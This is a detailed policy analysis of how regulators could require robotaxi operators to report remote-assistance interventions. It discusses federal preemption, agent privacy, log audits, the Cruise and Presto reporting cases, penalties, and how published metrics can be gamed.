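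An intervention count describes the performance of a paid service, and an operator can report 40 answered requests per 1,000 miles without expressing an opinion. A comparable case is *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), which concerned an Oregon law on drug prices. The law requires manufacturers to report the reasons for certain prices and increases, and it lets the state publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit rejected speech and property challenges to the law as a whole, but a company could still contest the release of a particular document.

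Later in 2025 the same court temporarily blocked a California law on reporting financial risks from climate change, but let a companion law on reporting emissions proceed. A brief interim order is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with a cautious approach to drafting, which is to require companies to report quantities and avoid requiring them to assess themselves.

The wording of a disclosure can draw objections even when the numbers do not. A law that required every robotaxi to display "not fully autonomous" would invite the objection that succeeded against the minerals rule, and so would a column headed "safety failures" that included every routine question to an agent. The agency should publish the figures on its own website under neutral headings and let operators add a short comment.

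### Whether Congress could override a state duty

When the Senate Judiciary Committee examined SB 1246 in April, it set out three ways federal law can displace state law: Congress can say so expressly, Congress can occupy a whole field, or a state rule can conflict with a federal one. The committee's staff correctly concluded that preemption was "not an issue" for the time being. The present Vehicle Safety Act stops states from setting a different performance standard where a federal one exists, but no federal standard covers remote assistance, and a duty to report is not a performance standard in any case.

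The SELF DRIVE Act would change the position by barring two kinds of state law, according to Bilirakis (2026), *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390*. States could not prohibit the sale or introduction of a vehicle whose manufacturer has prepared a safety case. They also could not make manufacturers report information about a "covered crash", meaning one that involves, for example, a death, an airbag, a police report or a tow. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes the bill more broadly, as preempting state laws on driverless vehicles, and reports union resistance to it. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill with support from Tesla and the operators' association, according to Office of Representative Robert E. Latta's *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles*.

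A state could still require monthly counts of interventions, because most interventions do not end in a crash. Rules on staffing and shifts seem even less likely to be barred, since the text expressly preserves state authority over a vehicle's operation where this is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. Operators would no doubt argue that an intervention rate measures performance, but that clause lists the powers states keep. An operator would first have to show that a count of interventions falls under one of the two prohibitions.

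The Bilirakis text would weaken crash reporting more. California could no longer demand its own reports of covered crashes and could enforce only a requirement identical to the federal one, so it could not add a field for whether an agent was connected. The text does not list that field for the federal report either, so an agent's role would appear only if the manufacturer mentioned it in the summary. Manufacturers would have at least 30 days to report a crash, compared with five now for serious ones. Their quarterly mileage reports would end after five years unless NHTSA extended the requirement by two more.

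The text would also bind state agencies to NHTSA's confidentiality rules for the crash data they receive. If NHTSA accepted a redaction, a Californian could not get the redacted information from the DMV.

A drafter can prepare for this by putting crash fields in a separate section and adding a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if that section is struck down. Enforcing the duty through fines would also help, since suspending a permit for late paperwork looks more like the kind of prohibition the bill forbids.

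#### Where the bill stands

A House subcommittee approved the bill on February 10 by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted no amid concerns about preemption and data. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement by mid-June. The committee's leaders hoped to attach the bill to a large transportation package.

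That package, the BUILD America 250 Act, already contains separate rules for driverless trucks. Despite the headline, Peters and colleagues describe a committee vote, of 62 to 2 on May 22. The truck rules would require remote drivers and dispatchers to be in the United States, and would count time spent monitoring a truck as driving time under the limits on truckers' hours. A new committee would advise on data standards and on how many trucks one person may be responsible for. The rules would also extend existing federal preemption on truck safety to driverless trucks, which could displace some state and local regulation, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. A state duty covering Aurora's agents is therefore more exposed to preemption than one covering Waymo's.

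Congress missed its September deadline for the package. In July the chair of the Senate's public works committee had already planned to extend highway programmes to December 11 (Ogozalek, 2026, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*). In mid-November campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the transportation bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Past experience gives states little reason to wait for Congress. The House passed Latta's first SELF DRIVE Act without opposition in 2017, but it never became law (Eno Center for Transportation, *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*).

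### Contractors abroad and workers' privacy

A vendor in Manila may have promised its client secrecy, and it has no permit that California could suspend. But the American operator already holds much of the evidence. Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car in its own databases, and its managers review quality checks with the vendors. It can therefore report the number, timing and accuracy of answers from the Philippines without asking the vendors. It may depend on them for pay records and rosters, so the reporting duty should give operators time to renegotiate any contract that keeps those records secret.

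Philippine data-protection law also covers the agents' personal records. An operator could comply with both sets of rules more easily if the regulator asked for a code for each agent instead of a name. The operator would keep the list matching codes to names, and the regulator would need it only when investigating a particular event.

Such codes matter in the United States too, because the companies' records reveal a lot about individual workers. Aurora links each session to an individual's user account, and May Mobility records agents' screens for whole shifts. Waymo gives 45% of its agents a random drug and alcohol test every three months. A regulator may need to know that the tests take place, but it doesn't need a file that links a person to a failed test and a list of mistakes.

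Leaving small groups out of published figures does not always keep their members anonymous. Suppose a company has 36 agents at one site and four at another, and publishes five decertifications in total and four at the larger site. Anyone can work out that one of the four people at the smaller site lost their certification, and their colleagues will know who. To prevent this, the regulator would have to withhold the larger site's figure too and publish only the total. Publishing exact times can also identify an agent who covers the night alone.

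The NTSB's account of the Austin school bus incident is a good example of what to publish and what to withhold. It gave the city where the agent worked but not the agent's name, so readers could see what went wrong without being able to identify the person to blame.

### Four levels of access

Regulators can combine four arrangements, and each suits different data.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness | Best used for |
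|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can check individual events | Can expose riders and agents | Field recoveries, long lane blockages, remote driving, and crashes in which an agent was connected |
| Published aggregates | Shows trends with little commercial harm | Hides unusual days and single mistakes | Answered requests, waiting times, vehicles per agent, typical shifts |
| Regulator-only access | Allows the most detail | The public has to trust the regulator | Software versions, hourly staffing, accuracy checks, operating manuals |
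| Access for vetted researchers | Brings independent analysis of sensitive records | Slow, and open to few people | Event records linked with shifts, workload and experience |

Incident reports published in full should still protect riders' privacy. For a stalled car, rounding the time to the hour and the location to the nearest junction would usually be enough, but not if the car stopped outside an isolated house. A single wrong answer from support staff that sends a car past a school bus should also be published in full, even if nobody was hurt, because a quarterly average would hide it.

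Most operators would accept regulator-only access, but on its own it is the weakest of the four options. A city would have no figures to support an objection to an expansion, and nobody could tell whether the regulator had read the reports. The March version of SB 1246 avoided these problems by combining detailed records for the agencies with public monthly totals.

An agency may do better to inspect the most sensitive records on the operator's premises than to collect them. Records that stay there are harder for rivals, hackers or people making records requests to obtain. However, the California act covers records that an agency "uses" as well as those it keeps, so a requester could still argue for access to the inspector's notes.

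Researchers could study questions that an agency may lack the statisticians to answer, such as whether remote-assistance agents make more mistakes late in a shift. One model is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request internal data from very large online platforms if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform has 15 days to object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, and must then propose another way to provide the data. Researchers studying remote assistance could work on a secure system that releases only checked results. The operator should be able to flag any secret that a draft reveals, but not to block findings it dislikes.

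Whichever fields are withheld, the law should make confidentiality temporary by default. An operator could claim it for a particular field, explain what harm publication would cause, and renew the claim after two years if publication would still be harmful. A breakdown by software version might help a competitor this spring, but by 2029 it would probably describe software that no car still runs.

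## Checking the reports and enforcing the duty

Anyone who sees an operator's figures needs some assurance that they are true. The records for checking them already exist, since all seven companies told Markey that they log remote sessions. A reporting duty would mainly need to require operators to preserve those logs and give an outsider access to them.

### What the logs contain

Some companies hold more than one record of the same event. May Mobility writes every agent's proposal into the vehicle's log and opens a ticket so staff can review it. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week. Interiano wrote that Aurora's safety organisation analyses crashes that happen during an active session.

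None of the companies told Markey how long it keeps these records. Motional referred to a retention policy, and May Mobility permanently deletes logs when their retention period ends. May Mobility also discards the raw data streamed to the agent after each session. This protects the privacy of people in the street, but a checker who sees only that the agent answered "No" cannot tell whether the answer was right. The company's screen recordings of agents' shifts might supply the missing picture if it keeps them long enough. A duty could require operators to save what the agent saw in a random sample of sessions, and in every session followed by a crash, a recovery or an alleged traffic violation. Software should choose the sample as each session ends, before anyone knows whether the agent made a mistake.

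Access to vehicle data also needs a legal basis. According to Tesla's letter, the data can be accessed only if there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires it. A routine check involves neither such an event nor consent, so the statute would have to require access.

The international standard ISO 7856:2025 covers remote support for low-speed automated vehicles and includes requirements for storing and logging data, according to iTeh Standards. It lists the types of data that the vehicle and support centre exchange but does not specify protocols, so a regulator would still have to set the file format. Tampering would be harder if operators numbered every session in sequence, because a deleted session would leave a gap. Operators could also send the regulator a daily hash, a short code computed from the day's file. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but it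 would no longer match if somebody later edited the file.

### Drawing a sample and matching it

The regulator, not the operator, should choose the sample of records to check. If a share p of the records is wrong, a random sample of n records has a (1 − p)^n probability of containing no wrong ones. If 1% are wrong, checking 300 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong record. If 0.1% are wrong, the same chance requires checking about 3,000.

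Checking a sample of log entries can reveal false entries but not missing ones. To find missing entries, a checker has to start from other records, for example by choosing vehicle-hours at random and searching the vehicle's data for inputs that the session log lacks. The San Francisco power cut would be a good test. A checker could take some of the cars that Waymo reported in the affected area, find where each stopped near a dark traffic signal, and see whether the log contains the requests recorded in the car's own data.

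Records that the operator does not control are more useful still.

| Record to compare | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|
| Vehicle data | Remote inputs or movements missing from the session log |
| Emergency-call records | Calls the operator did not log, or a response clock that started late |
| Towing invoices | Recoveries the operator left out |
| Payroll and vendors' invoices | Agents reported as on duty whom nobody paid |
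| Reports to other agencies | Different accounts of the same event |

Comparing two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many events are missing from both. Suppose an operator reports 80 blocked lanes in a month, a city's dispatchers record 50, and 40 events are on both lists. The operator reported 40 of the city's 50, or 80%. If it reported the same share of all events, there were about 100 (80 ÷ 0.8), so it missed about 20, including about 10 that the city also missed. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. In practice, a long blockage at a busy junction is likely to be on both, so the true number missed is probably higher.

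A regulator can check staffing claims against payroll. Keeping Waymo's 70 agents on duty at all times takes 11,760 agent-hours a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for breaks. The hours on payroll and vendors' invoices should add up to at least 11,760 a week.

Agents will know about some errors that comparing files can't reveal, such as an instruction to close difficult requests under an easier category. Aurora bans retaliation against employees who report safety concerns and tracks each report until somebody resolves it, but these reports go to Aurora itself. A duty should let agents report directly to the regulator, protect vendors' staff from retaliation too, and forbid operators from decertifying agents for reporting their own honest mistakes. An operator could still retrain an agent before they returned to work. American aviation has had a similar system since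 the 1970s. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

Federal law already pays some whistleblowers in the car industry, including contractors, if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. But it covers only serious violations of federal vehicle-safety law, so an agent who revealed that an operator had filed a false staffing report with California would probably get nothing.

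### How nursing homes stopped grading themselves

A regulator can require companies to base their staffing reports on records it can audit, as the United States did with nursing homes. Homes used to report their own staffing on a form at their annual inspection, giving the hours staff had worked in the preceding two weeks. The federal Medicare agency used these figures in its public star ratings. Congress ordered a change in 2010, and from July 2016 every home had to submit daily hours for each worker, including agency staff, based on payroll and other auditable records. The Medicare agency switched its ratings to the new data in April 2018.

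Kaiser Health News compared the two sets of figures that year for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, and the average fall was 12%. The daily records also showed patterns that a two-week total had hidden. In a 2019 study in *Health Affairs*, Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski found that staffing dropped at weekends, especially for registered nurses, and that it rose around the annual inspection and fell again afterwards.

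The gap does not prove that most homes lied, because a home could have brought in extra staff for the inspectors and accurately reported two weeks that were better than the rest of its year. A remote assistance centre could do the same for a site visit it knew about in advance, so a duty should require figures for every day and let the regulator choose which days to check.

The Medicare agency also uses a simple penalty for missing data. A nursing home that does not submit its hours, or whose records fail an audit, gets the lowest staffing rating. A regulator of driverless vehicles could similarly publish "not verified" next to an operator's name.

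Payroll records show the hours an employer paid for, but not how much of that time went to remote support. If a Waymo vendor's employee spends half a shift answering requests and half on another client's work, a count based on payroll alone would include that person as a full agent. Login records from the assistance software would show how the shift was divided.

### The audit of Waymo's remote assistance

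In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme and, separately, how it manages its safety case. The two reviews took several months. For remote assistance, the auditors examined training and working practices and spent several days at a site watching agents work. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, they also looked at cybersecurity and whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance or remote driving.

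They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 best practice. That standard is fairly undemanding. SAE International says the 25-page document gives guidelines, a "high-level process" and suggestions on training. The consortium's director told AutoVision News that it tries to keep its best practices "very open" so that any company can use them. That openness also makes them harder to fail. The industry wrote the standard itself, and Aurora says it led the work on the definitions.

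Waymo published a summary of the audit, about a page long. It gives the standard, the scope and the favourable conclusion, but not the number of sessions the auditors examined, the share of answers they found wrong, any shortcomings, or the site they visited. Waymo had published no intervention rate for the auditors to verify.

The San Francisco backlog and the wrong answer in Austin, which both came soon after the announcement, show the limits of this kind of audit. Neither event shows that TÜV SÜD did poor work, because a company can train its agents exactly as the best practice suggests and still have too few of them on a bad night. But an audit of procedures during a single visit is weak evidence of results, or of how the company will operate over the following year. Koopman made the latter point in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, arguing that Waymo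 lacked "ongoing independent oversight" of whether its practice matched its claims.

The consortium has since issued a second best-practice document, on the training, qualification and assessment of agents and on human factors that affect their performance (AVSC (2026)). A regulator could require a yearly audit against both documents. It should choose or at least approve the auditor, and have the auditor test a random sample of answers and publish the error rate and any shortcomings.

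### What Cruise left out

The best-known case of incomplete reporting in the industry began in San Francisco at about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Cruise had to explain this to several agencies, and each got an account without the dragging.

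The next morning, Cruise employees gave NHTSA a spoken summary that did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the relevant part from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day. But its written report omitted the dragging, as did a second report on October 11. Cruise did not correct the record until November 3, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

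A Cruise employee told an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission by telephone that the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted remote assistance, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). The commission asked for video on October 5 and received the full version on October 19.

The DMV stated in its suspension order, filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), that the video Cruise showed DMV staff ended at the vehicle's first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the complete video several times. The California Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account.

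| Authority | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Immediate suspension of the permits for driverless testing and commercial service | October 2023 |
| Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting | September 2024 |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine, under a three-year agreement to defer prosecution | November 2024 |

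The fines came to about $2.1 million. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped the driverless service in California immediately and had no set length (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise never restarted that service. The DMV also cited the safety of the vehicles, so the suspension was not purely a punishment for withholding information.

The California Public Utilities Commission's fine against Cruise shows how small a statutory maximum can be. Cruise first offered $75,000, and a judge at the commission asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had kept the commission uninformed. Cruise eventually paid the resulting $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) reports was the most the commission could impose.

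NHTSA had the video on the first day, but handing over raw data did not make Cruise's written report accurate, and an agency that relied on the report would have misunderstood the crash. A form with a yes-or-no field for "Did the vehicle move again after the first impact?" would have forced Cruise either to disclose the dragging or to state something false. This is another reason to give the remote agent's role its own field in crash reports.

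The settlement with NHTSA also produced better data than the ordinary rules did. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its vehicles and miles for each zip code, and its known traffic violations, including those without a citation. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that needed additional detail.

### Presto's "non-intervention" rate

Presto Automation sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the product eliminated human order taking and achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Most readers would have taken this to mean that the software handled more than 95 of every 100 orders without human help.

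Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the SEC, the agency that regulates what companies tell investors, describes workers in the Philippines and India who read transcripts of what customers had said and typed in their orders. The workers did this for every order in the first version of Presto's own software, and for about 70% in a later version that Presto began testing in June 2023.

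Presto's executives knew the term was a problem. In January 2023 one worried that the company was promoting its accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto began explaining its use of off-site workers that October, after learning of the SEC's investigation. The claim was too high even by Presto's own definition, because its software averaged 85% across restaurants and reached 95% only at some.

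An operator of driverless vehicles could make its intervention figures look impressive without falsifying any records. It could count field recoveries but leave out help from remote agents, or count interventions by its own employees but leave out those by a vendor's. Checking the logs would not catch this unless the law also defined whose interventions must be counted.

Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the law again but imposed no fine after considering its poor finances. The SEC also found that nobody at the company was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings. A reporting duty should therefore require a named executive to sign each report. If another company supplies some of the figures, the executive should also state who checked them, because Presto had passed on a supplier's rates without verifying them.

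### Penalties in California

SB 1246 sets civil penalties, but none for breaking its reporting section, which requires companies to file quarterly records. Under section 38806, in the text reproduced by GovBuddy, a city or county can seek up to $5,000 each time a company fails to dispatch field staff as required, and up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

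This gap gives companies an incentive not to report. Response times honestly reported to the DMV could help a city prove that a company dispatched field staff late, but the company risks no penalty under that section if it files nothing.

The law's two permit conditions do not close the gap. One bars the DMV from permitting vehicles without manual controls unless officials can have them moved or switched off. The other bars the DMV from renewing or expanding a permit unless the company certifies that it meets the emergency-line and staffing requirements. This second condition, which does not apply to heavy trucks, helps indirectly, because the certification would be false if reported waiting times showed that agents could not respond immediately.

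To punish a false or missing report, the state would have to use powers from outside the new chapter:

- **Misrepresentation.** The DMV can suspend a permit if a company has misrepresented "any information related to safety" of its technology, a rule it used against Cruise. A false count of immobilizations would probably qualify. False figures on the arrival of tow trucks might not, since they concern staff and not technology.
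- **False filings.** Section 20 of the Vehicle Code makes it unlawful to knowingly make a false statement, or conceal a material fact, in a document filed with the DMV. SB 1246 provides that violating its own chapter is not a crime, but section 20 is outside that chapter.
- **New permit rules.** Section 38750 lets the DMV write rules for suspending or revoking approvals. It could use this power to make timely, accurate reports a condition of every permit, which would cover a company that files nothing.
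- **The Public Utilities Commission.** A 2020 decision required robotaxi companies to send the commission every report that DMV regulations require. If that requirement still applies and the DMV writes the new records into its regulations, a false report would also mislead the commission. The commission can then fine the company or suspend its permit, and according to its ruling on Cruise it does not have to prove intent.

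The third option is the most direct, and the DMV has until July 2028 to use it.

Even the commission's fines might be too low to deter a large company. Suppose an operator reports ten more agents on duty around the clock than it employs. If each agent costs $30 an hour, the operator saves $648,000 in a 90-day quarter. A fine of $7,500 a day for the same period would be $675,000, but if the regulator catches only half of such cases, the expected fine is $337,500, which is less than the saving. At that detection rate, the fine would have to be at least twice the saving, or the risk of losing the permit would have to make up the difference.

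Penalties should also distinguish mistakes from deceit, or companies will hide their mistakes. A company that finds and promptly corrects an error should not be fined, and its correction should appear next to the original figure. Late reports could bring a daily fine that increases with fleet size. Suspension is better reserved for companies that knowingly file false reports or refuse to open their logs.

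### Britain's criminal offences

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than California law by making it a specific crime to withhold information relevant to vehicle safety, or to give false or misleading information relevant to it. The offence applies to licensed operators and the companies responsible for the driving system, and it can also apply to individual managers. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offence involving death or serious injury. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, so a British operator would have a strong reason to check its logs before reporting from them.

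Cruise's silence about the dragging would fit the basic offence well. It would fit the aggravated offence less well, because the incomplete reports came after the woman's injuries and did not cause them.

The offence would protect a report on support staff only where the information counts as relevant to safety. A concealed wrong answer about a school bus surely counts, and waiting times during a power cut probably do. A false figure for agents' pay is harder to link to safety, and prosecutors might hesitate even over understated shift lengths. The Act also allows civil penalties for breaches of regulatory requirements. If ministers require operators to report working conditions, those penalties would be a more practical way to enforce that requirement than a criminal trial.

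## What publication does to operators' behaviour

Accurate figures improve safety only if someone reads and acts on them and the operator responds by improving its service rather than just its figures. Studies of restaurants, hospitals and workplaces suggest that organisations do respond to publication, though not always as the law intended.

### Who would use the figures

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen "targeted transparency" policies, such as nutrition labels and school report cards. They concluded that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive".

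*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) sets out the steps by which disclosure is meant to work. A law makes companies release new information. Users notice it, understand it and change what they do. The companies then notice the change, work out why it happened and respond. A policy has effects if people or companies behave differently, but it is effective only if those changes serve its aim.

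With robotaxis, any of these steps could fail. A rider ordering a car will not look up a quarterly table on the DMV's website. Los Angeles restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window, where customers see them before deciding whether to go in. The nearest equivalent for a robotaxi would be a figure in the booking app.

Readers who do find the table may misunderstand it. When American factories had to disclose their toxic releases, journalists treated pounds of chemicals as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters". This encouraged managers to reduce the pounds released rather than the risk. Readers could make the same mistake with intervention rates by treating a low rate as proof of a capable car.

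A rider who understands the published figure may have no other robotaxi company to choose, and the cyclists and fire crews most affected by a stuck car are not the company's customers. Workers often have little choice either. According to Fung and colleagues, laws that made employers label hazardous substances had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions. A support agent who learns that a rival operator gives longer breaks may be in the same position.

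The most promising users of the published figures are therefore regulators, city councils and unions. Mortgage lending offers a precedent. A US law of 1975, strengthened in 1989, requires banks to disclose their lending by race, gender, income and area. Community groups used the data to negotiate with individual banks, and regulators considered it when a bank asked to merge with another. Banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. Robotaxi companies also need permission to expand, so an authority could publish a full year of figures before each permit decision, so that one good month before the application would count for little.

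Companies may also change their behaviour before the first figures appear. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw any numbers. To measure any such early response, the law could require operators to calculate their figures for the year before it passed, using the logs they already keep.

### Whether published scores improve performance

The most cited success is Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grade cards, introduced in January 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Before the cards, only 25% of the restaurants were clean enough for an A, according to Jin and Leslie's summary in *Choices*.

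Later evidence weakens the claim that restaurant hygiene grade cards reduced hospital admissions. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and that admissions were already falling by then. The original method also showed the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had no cards.

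Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still pronounced when compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones, so the health benefit remains unproven. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers.

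By then, nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. A robotaxi regulator could make a similar mistake by crediting publication for a fall in interventions that happened because a long construction project in the city had ended. Comparing the city with others where the same fleet drives would help the regulator avoid this.

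Robotaxis resemble restaurants only loosely. A diner who dislikes a restaurant's B grade can eat next door. An inspector also awards that grade, whereas a robotaxi company would count its own interventions.

Evidence from workplace safety is stronger. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cut-off, $40,000 in most regions. Employers just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise similar, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could isolate the effect of the publicity. After a press release, other employers complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the improvement in compliance from one press release.

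In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) put that number at 40 or more, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The draft reported 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, which suggests employers worried about what workers would do with the information.

Remote agents who work for vendors abroad probably have less bargaining power than workers in strongly unionised parts of the United States. The American Economic Association adds that declining unions and struggling local newspapers might weaken the effect of press releases. Still, the study is a good argument for publishing accounts of individual events. OSHA named one employer and described what its inspectors found there, and the NTSB's account of the Austin school bus is closer to that than a quarterly rate would be.

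### Avoiding the hard cases

Publication can also lead people to avoid work that might hurt their scores. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that the data leave out, so a surgeon could improve a score by turning away the sickest patients.

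Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) by examining elderly heart-attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. Surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack, so this group included patients they had turned away.

Among patients who had the surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point in the two states, compared with the others. But this was because surgeons were operating on healthier people. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by roughly two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. More of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably helped them, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

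Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found a more encouraging response to report cards among Pennsylvania's surgeons. They responded four times as strongly to learning how well they performed, even where this had no bearing on patient demand, as they did to profit. Patients took little notice of the report cards, according to Knowledge at Wharton, yet death rates fell even after adjustment for risk. Engineers at driverless-vehicle companies might respond similarly, since they already know their own fleet's intervention rate but not how it compares with their rivals'.

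An operator could lower its intervention rate by keeping its cars off difficult streets. If the hardest 5% of a fleet's miles produce 40% of its interventions, dropping those miles cuts interventions per mile by 37% (1 − 0.60 ÷ 0.95), although the cars drive no better than before.

Withdrawing cars from difficult streets may be sensible, unlike refusing a sick patient, because a car that cannot handle a street should not be on it. It does harm if a neighbourhood loses its service without anyone noticing, or if readers mistake the resulting change in intervention rates for technical progress. Publishing the service area alongside rates by road type would make both problems visible.

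Shahian (2017) attributes surgeons' avoidance of sick patients to their belief that the scores do not adequately account for their hardest cases. Operators are likely to have the same worry. A regulator that plans to compare operators should let them test its adjustment for driving conditions before it publishes any results.

### Asking for help less often

A more dangerous way to lower the rate is to make cars send fewer requests for help when their confidence is low. In a simple design, engineers could do this by lowering one setting, the confidence level below which a car sends a request.

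Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a month and meets 30,000 doubtful situations, of which 20,000 are easy and 10,000 are hard. A car deciding alone makes the wrong move in 1 of every 1,000 easy situations and 30 of every 1,000 hard ones. Agents make the wrong move in 5 of every 1,000 situations of either kind. One wrong move in ten breaks a traffic law, one in five immobilizes the car, and one in 500 causes a crash.

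| Monthly result | Cars ask in every doubtful case | Cars ask in every hard case | Cars ask in one hard case in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance requests | 30,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Requests per 1,000 miles | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong moves | 150 | 70 | 270 |
| Traffic violations | 15 | 7 | 27 |
| Immobilizations | 30 | 14 | 54 |
| Expected crashes | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

Having the cars request help only in hard cases is better than having them request it every time, because they handle easy cases better than the agents do. If they request help in just one hard case in five, the request rate is the lowest of all, but they make almost four times as many wrong moves as when they request it in every hard case. Someone who saw only the request rate would think both changes were improvements.

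The harmful change shows up within a month in violations and immobilizations. A rise from seven violations to 27 is far more than chance would normally produce. Detecting the change from crashes would take much longer, since even at the worst setting the fleet has a 58% chance of a month without one. A single crash would not be conclusive either, because there is a 13% chance of at least one in a month even when the cars ask for help in every hard case.

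This check works only if operators report the violations they know about, as Cruise had to under its settlement with NHTSA, not just those a police officer sees. Operators should also tell the regulator, in confidence, when they change what triggers a request. Reviewers could then examine a random sample of doubtful situations in which the cars sent no request.

### Other ways to improve a number

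An operator can save money by rushing its agents if nobody measures their accuracy. Suppose agents answer 20,000 requests a month, and the operator cuts the average handling time from 30 seconds to 20. It saves about 56 agent-hours a month, or $1,667 at $30 an hour. If the share of wrong answers rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, agents give 60 more wrong answers a month, and the operator saves about $28 for each extra wrong answer.

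An operator could even more easily reclassify requests as "status checks". Some factories similarly reduced their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it, and others may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals. The pollution reports still had some value. Fung and colleagues found that manufacturers reduced their overall releases of harmful chemicals despite the manipulation.

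For each tactic, a drafter can require a second figure that would get worse or reveal the change.

| Tactic | Figure that improves | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling requests "status checks" | Assistance requests | A count of every message between vehicle and agent, whatever its label |
| Dropping difficult streets | Interventions per mile | Service area, and rates by road type |
| Rushing agents | Handling time | Accuracy of a random sample of answers |
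| Sending field staff instead of driving remotely | Remote driving | Field recoveries and time spent blocking a lane |
| Leaving police or firefighters to move the car | Field recoveries by the operator's own staff | Emergency-call records, and a count of vehicles that outsiders moved |
| Driving on when the car should stop | Immobilizations | Traffic violations and hard braking |

Shifting work to the police deserves particular attention because it saves the operator money at public expense. If an officer moves a car after ten minutes, the operator avoids a field recovery, and the blockage may be shorter than if field staff had come. The operator's figures for field recoveries and blockage time can improve because police did the company's work.

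### What has changed driverless fleets so far

Nobody can yet show how publishing an intervention rate affects American operators, because all seven that Markey asked refused to disclose theirs. Publishing other kinds of data has had clearer effects.

Mandatory crash reports contributed to a recall. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after 22 reports of collisions and apparent traffic violations, some of which it had received under its crash-reporting order. A year later, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because the cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA needed the reports for this, but did not need to publish them.

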